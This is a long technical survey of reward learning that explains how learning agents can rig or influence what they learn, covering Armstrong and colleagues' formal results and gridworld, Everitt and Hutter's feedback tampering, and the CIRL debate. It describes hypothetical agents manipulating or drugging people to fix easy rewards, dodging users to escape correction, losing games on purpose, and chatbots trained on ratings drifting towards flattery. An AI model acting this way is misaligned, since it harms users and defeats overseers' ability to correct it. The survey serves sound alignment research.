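If all four combinations are equally likely, no η can reproduce the rule. Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The rule then makes R_B certain, while BB and BD remain equally likely. The probability of R_B must therefore average 1 across those two environments, so it must be 1 in each. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning applied to BD and DD requires the probability of R_D in BD to be 1. These requirements contradict each other because, under the rule, the right career in BD depends on which parent the child asks.

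In the riggable case, the child already knows how each parent would answer, so it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

These properties are relative to the agent's prior, which may be wrong. A child who wrongly believes that its parents agree has no reason to prefer asking one over the other, yet its career still depends on which one it asks. The drinks assistant's conclusion depended on its own menu in much the same way. Armstrong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agent knows the relevant probabilities. Their conditions therefore rule out deliberate steering by a well-informed agent, but a misinformed one can still steer by accident.

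A small change in what the agent can do may also determine whether it can steer what it learns. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a bot that guards the private part of an online forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only check passwords, or send users a fixed request to enter one, it learns a fact about each user that it cannot alter. If its designers let it send any message, its best policy is to tell everybody the password and then admit them. The test for admission is the same in both cases, so a designer who checked only the learning rule would miss the problem.

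### Steering that leaves the average unchanged

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. After heads, it plays white and its reward function R_W is 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and its reward function is 1 if white fails to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides.

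The probability of ending up with R_W is 1/2 whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps earns its reward by losing, and losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning it, so swapping is its best action. The martingale condition does not prevent this because it constrains only the overall probability of each reward function, not whether the agent receives the one that goes with its side of the board.

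Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. A treatment may have no effect on average because it helps some patients and harms as many others. Unriggability resembles the agent's actions having no average effect on the reward function, while uninfluenceability resembles their having no effect in any individual case. In the chess game, swapping changes the reward function every time, in one direction after heads and in the other after tails.

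An agent might also use this loophole to save time. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post by Armstrong, an agent can either wait for a human to confirm one of two equally likely reward functions or pick one at random itself. If the learning rule accepts either result, picking at random leaves the average unchanged and avoids the wait, but the agent learns nothing from the human. The process becomes uninfluenceable if the rule counts only the human's confirmation.

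### How the properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because its reward function depends only on the environment, and an agent that uses Bayes' rule, like the drinks assistant, never expects its own actions to shift its conclusions about a fixed fact.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The two processes give every policy the same value, so they have the same optimal behaviour.

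The proof enlarges the set to include every *deterministic* environment, that is, every complete list of what the agent would observe after each possible sequence of actions. The enlarged set is no less realistic as far as the agent can tell, because *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) had shown that, for a finite number of turns, any partially observable environment is equivalent to a deterministic one in which all the uncertainty concerns the starting state. There are usually far more such lists than histories, which leaves enough freedom to attach a reward function to each list so that the averages take the required values.

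The attached reward functions can be strange, however. For the child who considers all four combinations equally likely, the construction gives:

- in BB, (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D;
- in DD, (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B;
- in BD and DB, (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D.

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD remain equally likely, and the average of their reward functions equals R_B, as the rule requires. But in BB, where both parents recommend banking, the supposedly true reward function penalises any success as a doctor, even though neither parent asked for that penalty.

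The same construction works for the chess game. It treats how the coin would land after a swap and how it would land without one as two separate facts, and gives each combination its own reward function. The agent is then formally learning facts about its environment, but it still loses on purpose. The converse theorem therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. Uninfluenceability offers protection only if the facts the agent learns about are the ones its designers had in mind.

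### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable process can also lead the learner to choose an action that is worse under every candidate reward function. Suppose, as before, that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. Asking her gives a reward of 9 under R_B and 0 under R_D, while asking the father gives 10 and 1, so asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks the mother, because her answer makes R_B the reward function and gives the child 9, whereas the father's answer makes it R_D and gives the child 1.

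Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better according to every reward function the process could select. They proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. For example, if all four combinations of answers are equally likely, asking the mother is worth an average of (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 and asking the father (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child asks the father. Each reward function is equally likely whichever parent the child asks, so asking the mother has no benefit to offset its penalty.

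The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose one policy does better than another under every reward function. For each reward function, pick a threshold between the second policy's best result and the first policy's worst. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average threshold. The first policy's value is above that threshold and the second's is below it, so the second cannot be the best policy.

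For riggable processes, the theorem is that some *relabelling* of the reward functions always makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling keeps the learning rule but changes which reward functions it hands out. The reasoning starts from the fact that, in a riggable process, there must be a point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions. Call them R₁ and R₂, and relabel them so that they pay as follows:

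| | Pays for action a | Pays for action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| R₁, expected after a | 1 | 2 |
| R₂, expected after a′ | −1 | 0 |

Action a′ gives 1 more reward than a under both R₁ and R₂. But the agent takes a, because it would then learn R₁ and get a reward of 1, whereas taking a′ would lead it to learn R₂ and get a reward of 0.

The theorem rules out a riggable learning rule that is safe whatever the reward functions are. A particular riggable process may still waste no reward with the reward functions it actually has. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing under either reward function by asking the mother. But to rely on a riggable rule, a designer would need to know a good deal about the reward functions in advance, and they were being learned because nobody could write them down.

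### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a small simulation, set on a grid of twelve squares, to see whether a trained agent would find these policies. A pile of money is one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money earns a reward of 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it receives settles the reward function. If it asks neither parent, each reward function keeps a probability of 50 percent.

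The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this rule unchanged, with one that used a counterfactual version. Under the counterfactual version, the correct reward function is the one the agent would have learned by walking straight east to the mother, whether or not it goes there. They trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup. They treated the mother's answer as the truth when scoring the results.

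| Parents' answers | Standard agent's best policy | Value by its own rule | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, then do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
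| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Ask the father, then do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setup, the mother always says "banker", and the standard agent's training reflects this. But its rule makes R_B certain only if her answer is part of the history, so the agent spends five turns walking two squares east to ask her, two back and one north. The counterfactual agent goes directly to the money in one turn. Skipping the question would have been better under both reward functions, so this is a case of sacrificing reward with certainty.

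The second setup produces the opposite fault. Both parents would say "doctor", and asking either would leave the agent with a reward function that gives at most 1. By not asking, the agent keeps the 50 percent weight on R_B, so the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own rule. The correct reward function gives nothing for money, so the agent's true reward is −0.1, the penalty for one turn.

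In the third setup, the process is unriggable, so the standard agent cannot make "banker" more likely. It asks the father because he is closer. Going to him and then to the money or the stethoscope takes three turns and yields 9.7 or 0.7, for an average of 5.2. Going to the mother instead takes five turns and averages 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong item and ends with −0.3, which brings its average down to 2.45.

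That last figure depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. This choice doesn't affect the first two results, because the detour in the first wastes reward under either career and the parents agree in the second.

The parents' answers never change in these experiments, so the agent steers only by choosing whether to ask and which parent to ask. It doesn't need to plan to deceive anyone, because it arrives at these policies by trial and error. But the researchers wrote the learning rule by hand to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often learning rules in larger systems have the same flaw.

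### The reward that would have been written

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable learning process. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain an hour from now, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put something in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

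The same method can convert any learning process ρ into an uninfluenceable one. The designers choose a default policy π₀ and define, for each environment μ,

P(R | η, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

This is the probability that the original process would have selected R if the agent had followed the default. It depends on the environment and the default, but not on what the agent actually does.

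The designers therefore have to choose the default carefully. In the gridworld, the default of walking east makes the mother's answer decisive, while a default of walking west would have made the father's decisive. A default of asking nobody would give each career a probability of 1/2 in every environment. The resulting agent would be uninfluenceable and would go straight for the money in all four setups, because no answer could change those probabilities.

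The agent also has to predict what would have happened under the default. This is easy when two parents stand in fixed squares and always give the same answer, but harder when the agent must predict what a person would have said in a conversation that never took place. The designers must also define the process beforehand, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that for "asking a parent" this means specifying what counts as asking and what counts as a parent.

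Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's actions affect what people see and therefore what changes they make. This conflicts with the usual reason for keeping people involved, which is to correct a mistaken reward function when the agent starts to exploit it. An uninfluenceable process requires the designers to work out much more in advance. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

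They also describe a purely algebraic way to make a process unriggable, by adding a correction to the reward function after each action so that the averages match. Suppose that asking nobody makes the child a banker, while asking a parent leads to either career with equal probability. If "ask nobody" is the default, the correction turns the answer "banker" into (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D and the answer "doctor" into (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D. The average is now R_B whatever the child does, but neither answer keeps its ordinary meaning. The correction would not help in the chess game, which is already unriggable.

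### Remedies for feedback tampering

Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the same problem under the name *feedback tampering*, which includes both manipulating the person who gives feedback and preventing them from giving any. They represent each design as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and look for paths from the agent's action through the feedback to its reward. If any such path bypasses the agent's later decisions, the agent may gain by controlling the content of the feedback. If every path passes through a later decision, the feedback affects the reward only by informing those decisions, so the agent gains only by making it more informative.

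Everitt and Hutter give the example of a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and two advisers. An expert reports truthfully which objects the user wants. A fool always says that both rocks and diamonds are valuable. An agent that takes all feedback at face value has an incentive to visit the fool and then collect everything. Everitt and Hutter compare three ways of removing this incentive.

The simplest approach is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function and ignore the possibility that feedback will change it. The agent then has no reason to visit the fool, because the visit would not improve its current score. But it is poorly prepared for legitimate changes. It might spend time moving rocks to the goal area and then, after a correction, have to clear them away to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to repair a broken feedback channel. And its actions can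 still affect what it learns, even though it does not choose them for that purpose.

Making the agent anticipate changes to its reward function, without altering anything else, would make the problem worse. If the agent judges outcomes by its current reward function but foresees that a new one would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user and keep the current one.

A second remedy is to treat the user's reward parameter θ as a hidden fact and infer it by Bayes' rule. For every policy π, the agent's probabilities then satisfy

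E[P(θ | states, feedback) | π] = P(θ),

which is the martingale condition again. An agent that knows the fool gives the same answer whatever θ is will learn nothing from him and has no reason to visit. It also has a reason to keep the user able to give feedback, and to avoid actions that would be hard to undo if it turned out to be wrong about θ. Everitt and Hutter place CIRL in this group, though whether it meets these conditions is disputed.

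These benefits depend on the human model, which here is the probability of each piece of feedback given θ and the situation. The agent never observes θ, so it cannot learn this probability from its data, and the designers must supply it. If they give the fool and the expert equal credibility, the agent may consult both and average their answers. The Boltzmann formula doesn't solve this, because it describes a person pursuing their own goals, and feedback the agent has corrupted may not fit that description. Even with a correct model, an agent that gains from better information might interrogate the user forcefully to get it.

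The third remedy uses counterfactual feedback. The agent predicts what feedback it would have received under a policy known to be safe, such as one that stays in the half of the grid where only the expert can be found. It then passes the predicted feedback to a simple reward model, which does not need to correct for tampering because none would have occurred. This reduces the dependence on a human model, but requires the agent to learn how feedback arises and to assume that it would arise in the same way under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under that policy, such as an objection to something the agent did only under its actual policy.

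Both the Bayesian and the counterfactual designs are uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Everitt and Hutter propose combining either one with the simplest remedy, applied to the agent's method of interpreting feedback. The agent would anticipate new feedback but plan as if this method would never change. People could then replace a faulty method without giving the agent a reason to resist. This partly answers the objection about modification at run time. People's changes to the method would still depend on what the agent does, but the agent would gain nothing by influencing them.

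Such changes matter most for the Bayesian design, because whether it accepts correction depends on the human model being right. With a wrong model, even an agent that does perfect Bayesian inference can become confident in the wrong θ and then treat further feedback as uninformative. Everitt and Hutter warn that such an agent may not even tolerate changes to its objective unless people can correct the model itself.

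## Theory: the dispute over bias in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter put CIRL among the designs in which the machine cannot influence what it learns. Researchers had disputed this since September 2016, when Stuart Armstrong claimed in a blog post that a CIRL machine would push its conclusions towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. Paul Christiano and Jessica Taylor replied in the comments that no machine fitting the definition of CIRL would do this. The argument continued in further posts until 2018, with a follow-up in 2020.

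### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) starts from how little CIRL specifies about the human player, who knows the reward function and plays well, perhaps with some simple noise. Real people also have biases, mixed motives and false beliefs, and the machine has to separate these from their values. If the designers don't specify how to do this, the machine must choose a method itself, and its choice affects its own score.

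Suppose a machine can predict and influence what people do, and assumes that they are perfectly rational. Armstrong argued that it could then force a person to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Giving the machine several human models to choose from would not solve this, because it could steer the choice between them in the same way. Better psychology might not help either. Someone standing on a glass balcony may believe they are safe and still feel in danger. A machine that modelled this distinction would predict people better, but it would also have another way to reclassify a preference as a bias.

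In the comments, Armstrong gave the example of someone who is ordered at gunpoint to say they are perfectly happy, and obeys. A sensible human model implies that the person is lying, while a model that assumes people are always rational implies that they enjoy being threatened.

Taylor objected that CIRL treats the person's reward function as a historical fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition of the game supports this reading, because θ is fixed before play begins and the robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, whatever anyone later says about it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, likewise presents CIRL as an attempt to remove the machine's incentive to game human oversight. Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of CIRL that would manipulate people in this way, and pointed to an earlier essay about a machine that does mishandle its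 own learning.

### The robot that avoids its user

In that essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, a robot has to deliver an item from a shop. It assigns probability 0.6 to the user wanting the item at home and 0.4 to the user wanting it at the office. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. One route to the user's home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot heading for the wrong place, they will say so, and the robot will change course.

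The robot finds the reward function that best explains the user's behaviour so far, currently "home", and maximises it. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 0.4 chance that the user will redirect it to the office, which is worth nothing according to "home". The robot will therefore accept any detour with a penalty below 0.4 to avoid being corrected. Averaging the two reward functions reduces the fault but doesn't remove it. The table gives the value of each route before subtracting the detour penalty.

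| What the robot maximises | Avoid the user | Pass the user |
|---|---|---|
| Its current best guess, "home" | 1 | 0.6 |
| The current average of "home" and "office" | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Whichever reward function the user really has | 0.6 | 1 |

In the last row, the robot would sacrifice up to 0.4 to meet the user. It has the same information in all three rows, but in the first two it evaluates future outcomes using its current beliefs, even though it knows those beliefs will change.

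Christiano proposed two remedies. One is for the robot to learn preferences about its own conduct. Users would obviously say no if asked whether the robot should dodge them to escape correction, and the robot can learn this preference like any other. It then learns something closer to a set of robust instructions than to the person's values, since nobody cares about a robot's route for its own sake.

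The other remedy (last row of the table) gives the robot the fixed but indirect goal of maximising expected reward under the probabilities it will hold after all its interactions, including future ones. If the goal covered only past interactions, the robot would again avoid the user. Christiano found this remedy more attractive in principle, and easy to implement in simple settings. It is harder to implement when the robot cannot compute the probabilities exactly, whereas learned preferences about conduct adapt easily to limited memory and approximate inference.

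Armstrong replied that the indirect goal is safe only if the designers define it correctly. Suppose the trip to the office uses energy worth 0.3. If the user's answer *makes* a destination the right one, asking honestly is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, while forcing the user to say "home" is worth 1, so the robot will force the answer.

Christiano thought that nobody would define the goal like this. The natural approach is to treat what the user wants as a hidden fact and their words as evidence of it. A forced answer then gives the robot no information, so it would deliver to the user's home and be right 60 percent of the time, for a value of 0.6. It does better to ask honestly, which has a value of 0.88.

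Christiano relied on the fact that Bayesian learning about values is unbiased if the machine's actions cannot affect those values. Armstrong accepted this but thought that most proposals for value learning did not meet this condition.

Christiano also argued that a wrong human model would not bring the incentive back. A machine might believe that people's statements about their values are perfectly reliable, even though it could easily make them say anything. If it treats a statement as evidence of fixed values, it must believe that its actions don't affect what the person says, so it has no reason to try to change the statement. Christiano could not construct a Bayesian machine that would manipulate someone for the sake of the evidence.

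### Taylor's drug example

Taylor made the same point with a numerical example. A machine chooses whether to give a person a drug, and afterwards the person says whether they like it. The machine's prior probability that they like the drug is 0.4. Its human model is that they report correctly 80 percent of the time, whether or not they have been drugged. The drug is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and going without it is worth 0.

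If the machine gives the drug, it expects to hear "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Bayes' rule then gives

P(likes it | "yes") = 0.32 / 0.44 = 8/11 ≈ 0.73,
P(likes it | "no") = 0.08 / 0.56 = 1/7 ≈ 0.14.

The average of these probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the machine's starting probability of 0.4. Giving the drug is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the machine doesn't give it. If it did, a "yes" would mislead it, but it has no reason to seek that answer.

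Taylor then tried to reconstruct a machine that would behave as Armstrong feared. It has two human models. An interpretive model, Q, is the one above, with its 80 percent reliability. A separate predictive model, P, forecasts what people actually do. The machine scores each action *a* by

score(a) = Σ P(answer | a) · Σ Q(θ | answer, a) · R(a; θ),

where the outer sum runs over the possible answers and the inner one over the possible values of θ. Suppose P correctly predicts that a drugged person always says "yes". The machine then foresees that it will end up with a probability of 8/11 that the person likes the drug. It scores giving the drug at 5 × 8/11 − 5 × 3/11 ≈ +2.27, and so it gives it.

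| | One model for both jobs | Separate predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" after the drug | 0.44 | 1 |
| Expected belief that the person likes it | 0.4 | 8/11 |
| Score for giving the drug | −1 | +2.27 |
| Score for not giving it | 0 | 0 |

If P also predicts that an undrugged person always says "no", the machine's expected belief is 8/11 if it gives the drug and 1/7 if it withholds it. The learning process is riggable because this expected belief depends on the machine's action. The prediction need not be certain. With these numbers, the machine gives the drug whenever the probability of a "yes" under P is above 11/18, or about 61 percent.

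A reader's comment on Armstrong's 2018 post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example of sacrificing reward with certainty, in which a machine chooses whether to ask permission before giving someone a drug. Asking permission always earns 2 more than giving the drug without asking. But if the machine gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns that giving is worth 5. If it asks, the person refuses and it learns that asking is worth only 1. The machine therefore gives the drug without asking.

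Taylor said this two-model design was inconsistent with the research on IRL and CIRL, and that, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed it as a good way to learn values. Christiano called it an unusual architecture. If the interpretive model is bad, designers should replace it, and adding a second model that contradicts it does not solve the problem.

A single model can also include P's information. If it represents that drugged people say "yes" whether or not they like the drug, a "yes" gives the machine no evidence about whether the person likes it, so its belief stays at 0.4 and giving the drug is still worth −1. Better prediction does no harm here because the model also accounts for why the person says "yes".

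### One model that still gives the drug

Armstrong denied having two models in mind and answered with a different construction in *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward*, also from 2016. Its machine has a single human model and treats the person's values as a fact that cannot be changed. The machine can force heroin on the person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. People who are forced to take heroin seek it desperately, while those left alone mildly avoid it.

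The machine has twenty-five candidate reward functions. Five are simple, ranging from strong liking (+2 for getting the drug, −2 for going without) to strong dislike (the reverse). The other twenty are compound, with one attitude when the drug is forced and a different one when it isn't. In the machine's human model, people always act on their reward function.

At first the machine assigns a probability of 0.45 each to mild dislike and strong dislike. Those two hypotheses contribute 0.45 × (−1) + 0.45 × (−2) = −1.35 to the expected value of forcing the drug and +1.35 to the value of refraining. The remaining hypotheses have too little probability to change the decision, so the machine leaves the person alone.

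Then, before acting, the machine learns how people react in each case. The only one of its hypotheses that fits is that the person strongly likes heroin if it is forced on them and mildly dislikes it if it isn't. Under that reward function, forcing the drug is worth 2, because the person gets something they strongly like. Refraining is worth 1, because they avoid something they mildly dislike, so the machine forces the drug.

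No belief in this story depends on what the machine does, so Christiano's condition holds. The error is in the human model, which ignores the possibility that the drug overrides what the person wanted, and more knowledge of people made the machine's behaviour worse. Armstrong stressed that observation cannot correct the error, because a complicated enough reward function makes any behaviour look rational.

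A commenter found a gap in the construction. The person never chooses whether the machine forces the drug, so the machine cannot learn from their behaviour how the two cases compare. Adding 2 to the reward when the machine refrains would not change how the person acts, but it would make refraining worth 3 while forcing is still worth 2. The machine's decision therefore depends on a constant that has to come from the prior.

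Armstrong suggested that desperately seeking heroin is a sign of high reward in the drugged case. The commenter asked why it should not equally be a sign of a large penalty for going without, and Armstrong conceded the point. The commenter also objected to the phrase "easier to satisfy", since addicts might demand twice as much heroin as the machine could supply. The example therefore proves that a machine with fixed values and one model can decide to drug someone, but it doesn't establish a general tendency towards easily satisfied values.

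### Compound rewards inside a CIRL game

In 2018 Armstrong restated the objection in CIRL's own notation. The game begins in a fixed state where nothing earns reward, and the next state doesn't depend on what either player does first. The robot's first action would ordinarily be irrelevant, but one of the available actions is manipulative: a trick, a drug or effective propaganda. If the robot takes it, the person goes on to pursue θ′. Otherwise they pursue θ. Let I′ be 1 if the robot manipulates and 0 if it doesn't. The person's policy is then

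π = I′ · π(θ′) + (1 − I′) · π(θ).

The robot can predict this policy without knowing θ or θ′, but it still has to decide what the policy shows about the person's values. It could treat the person as partly irrational and try to separate their values from their mistakes, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had argued that behaviour alone is not enough to separate the two. A robot that could already recognise its own actions as manipulative would not have this problem.

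The other option is to treat the person as rational and look for a reward function that fits both halves of the policy. An ordinary CIRL reward depends only on the current state and actions, so it may not be able to refer back to the robot's first move. If the designers allow rewards to depend on the whole history, there is one that fits:

R(θ″) = I′ · R(θ′) + (1 − I′) · R(θ).

The robot can now conclude that the person has always known θ″ and is communicating it rationally. It only updates its probabilities over a fixed parameter, so its learning is formally unbiased. The rule about histories is also easy to get around, because an ordinary reward function can have the same effect if the state records the manipulation.

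A version of the drinks example shows the effect. Suppose the person prefers tea, but an advertising campaign by the assistant would make them prefer coffee. The assistant can obtain tea on 60 percent of days and coffee on 90 percent, and a drink is worth 1 to someone who wants it. Under the compound reward, running the campaign is worth 0.9 and leaving the person alone is worth 0.6, so the assistant runs the campaign. But the campaign is worth 0 under the person's original preference for tea, while leaving them alone is still worth 0.6.

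Armstrong made three objections to calling this unbiased. It is false, because the person knows θ and not θ″. It changes nothing in practice, because the robot still decides which reward function the person will pursue, and does so by comparing how much it can earn under each. And the compound reward is not even unique. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the person's behaviour fits every reward of the form

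I′ · (c′ · R(θ′) + d′) + (1 − I′) · (c · R(θ) + d), with c and c′ positive.

With d = 0.4 and the other constants left neutral, leaving the person alone is worth 1.0, more than the campaign. With c′ = 0.5, the campaign is worth only 0.45, again less than leaving the person alone. The person's behavior after the robot's first move doesn't distinguish these cases, so whether the robot manipulates depends on the prior over the constants.

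Designers could fix this by choosing the prior so that both branches have the same expected value, and the robot would gain nothing by preferring one. Proposed *indifference* methods do something similar for off switches. Carey and Everitt explain that these methods give the machine a compensating reward, calculated so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown.

But the designers would first have to identify which rewards are compound, and Armstrong argued that they cannot be identified by logic alone. Suppose R(θ‴) is the opposite mixture, with θ if the robot manipulates and θ′ if it doesn't. Then R(θ) equals I′ · R(θ‴) + (1 − I′) · R(θ″), so it looks compound if R(θ‴) and R(θ″) are treated as the basic rewards. A prior that favours simple descriptions might distinguish compound rewards from basic ones, but Armstrong doubted it, because "This person maximises the stimulation of their opioid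 receptors" is a much simpler description than any accurate account of what a person values.

The person might help settle the constants. If they could block the advertising and did so, a robot that assumed they were rational would infer that they valued the unmanipulated branch more. Armstrong noted that the person would need to know what the robot might do to them and be able to express their view in time.

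One commenter questioned whether CIRL can represent manipulation at all. Both players see the full state, and the only thing hidden from the robot is θ, which never changes. Neither the state nor θ can therefore represent a change in the person's mind. The game would need another hidden variable for the person's state of mind, and a transition rule that lets the robot's actions alter it. If that is right, CIRL gives the robot no incentive to change people's minds partly because the game leaves out such changes.

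Another commenter thought these failings were minor, because nobody can expect a machine to work out what a person wants if the person can't. That reply is fair when someone is confused from the start, but the tea drinker knew what they wanted until the assistant intervened.

### What each side needs to assume

The 2020 sequel, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, narrowed the disagreement. In it, Armstrong argued that choosing a prior is the easy part, and that nearly all the difficulty is in the rule that connects behaviour to values. Rohin Shah replied that an optimal policy for a CIRL game cannot rig its learning, because the game has one true reward function and the policy must be Bayesian about it.

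Shah then described what such a policy might do if it assumed Boltzmann-rational people but interacted with real ones. It could give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, observe that they ask for more, and supply it from then on. The person would end up addicted, even though the policy would never plan to create the craving in order to earn easy reward.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, answered that a machine already able to predict how people react would not need the test. Every part of the machine would treat a compound reward as consistent with the facts, and no part would be tricking another. Designers also cannot simply ban compound rewards, because people have them. For example, people want food when they are hungry but not when they are full. Shah agreed that updating over all reward functions, on the assumption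 that people are rational, would be "very strange and probably unsafe", but considered this a different fault from rigging. Armstrong accepted that there is no rigging if the machine learns only about things it cannot influence.

Christiano, Taylor and Shah are therefore right about incentives, provided that the person's values are fixed before the machine acts, the machine uses the same probabilities to interpret behaviour as to predict it, and it chooses the best plan under those probabilities. These conditions can hold even when the human model is inaccurate, but then the absence of an incentive to steer gives little protection.

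*CIRL Wireheading*, a post from 2017, gives an example in which the supervisor is neither drugged nor irrational. A machine can be in either of two states, and in one of them its sensors misread the supervisor's actions. The supervisor keeps trying to leave the faulty state, but the sensors register each attempt as an attempt to stay. The machine infers that the supervisor likes being there, so its best policy is never to leave, even though it didn't seek out the false evidence.

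An accurate model doesn't prevent manipulation either, if the machine benefits from manipulation for some other reason. Carey and Everitt describe a person who wants one of three things and reports which. A machine that asks honestly scores 2/3. Manipulating the person before asking scrambles the report, but a CIRL machine that knows how the scrambling works can decode it and score more than 2/3. If the report is scrambled differently from how the machine expects, it scores −2/3, less than the 0 it would get by shutting down.

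Armstrong's argument needs stronger premises than his first post suggested. It holds only if the machine predicts people well, continues to treat them as rational, and considers rewards that depend on its own interference, and if its prior does not happen to favour leaving people alone. Designers could avoid any one of these conditions.

How likely they are to avoid them depends on how Taylor's sensible machine responds to evidence that contradicts its model. The model predicts that 44 percent of drugged people will say "yes". If a hundred drugged people in a row say "yes", the machine has to revise the model. It could conclude that the drug distorts what people say, and continue to withhold it. It could also conclude that people come to like the drug once they have had it, and may then start handing it out. Both explanations fit the hundred answers equally well, so the choice between them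 depends on the designers' assumptions. Taylor had asked Armstrong whether his real concern was that the machine's model would predict badly and the machine would eventually adopt another. This is the strongest version of Armstrong's case. Christiano also doubted that anyone could build a good enough model, but he regarded that as a separate criticism.

### Training on live ratings

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings produces something close to the two-model machine, though that machine may be an unusual design for a Bayesian agent. The developers supply the interpretive model when they decide that a thumbs-up means a good answer. Reinforcement learning takes the place of an explicit predictive model by trying out answers on real people and reinforcing whatever they rate highly, for whatever reason. In Taylor's formula, Q is the developers' reading of a thumbs-up and P is how users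 really behave, and the procedure doesn't ensure that they match.

Shah accepted that this kind of arrangement leads to rigging, and described it as one that trains the controller, which acts, but not the estimator, which infers what people want. CIRL in effect trains both together, so the controller cannot have any information about people that the estimator lacks.

How closely the chatbot resembles Taylor's machine depends on what training gives it credit for. In a single pass of RLHF, the chatbot cannot affect the ratings. In repeated rounds it can, but ordinary training within a round gives it no credit for doing so. The resemblance is closer when the reward comes from a rating the user gives after the answer has affected them. It is closer still when training counts reward over a whole conversation, because an early message can then earn credit for putting the user in a generous mood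 later.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving deployed conversational models, reports this problem in practice. Models fitted to users' thumbs-up and to their decisions to continue chatting agreed well with an ordinary reward model in a small study, but were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning on live traffic. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. The fitted models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the quality of the latest answer. After a failed experiment, the developers used these signals only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers.

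The same report found that users often don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, and wait for the final answer instead. A model fitted to their ratings therefore favors long answers over clarifying questions, which discourages a chatbot trained on thumbs-up from asking them. In Christiano's example, by contrast, a robot that treated its user's wishes as an unknown fact would have given something up to meet the user and be corrected.

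Replacing the two models with one would require estimating how often people approve of a flattering answer that is bad for them. Ratings alone are not enough to estimate this rate, because a thumbs-up looks the same whether the answer was good or merely pleasant.

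## Theory: why behaviour does not settle what a person values

A thumbs-up, like many other kinds of behaviour, fits more than one set of values. Even unlimited observation of a person may not show what they value, because habits, errors and false beliefs also shape what they do.

### One choice rate, several conclusions

Suppose a person picks option A over option B 73 percent of the time, in so many trials that the figure is exact. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of picking A are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. Therefore

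gap = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β ≈ 1 / β.

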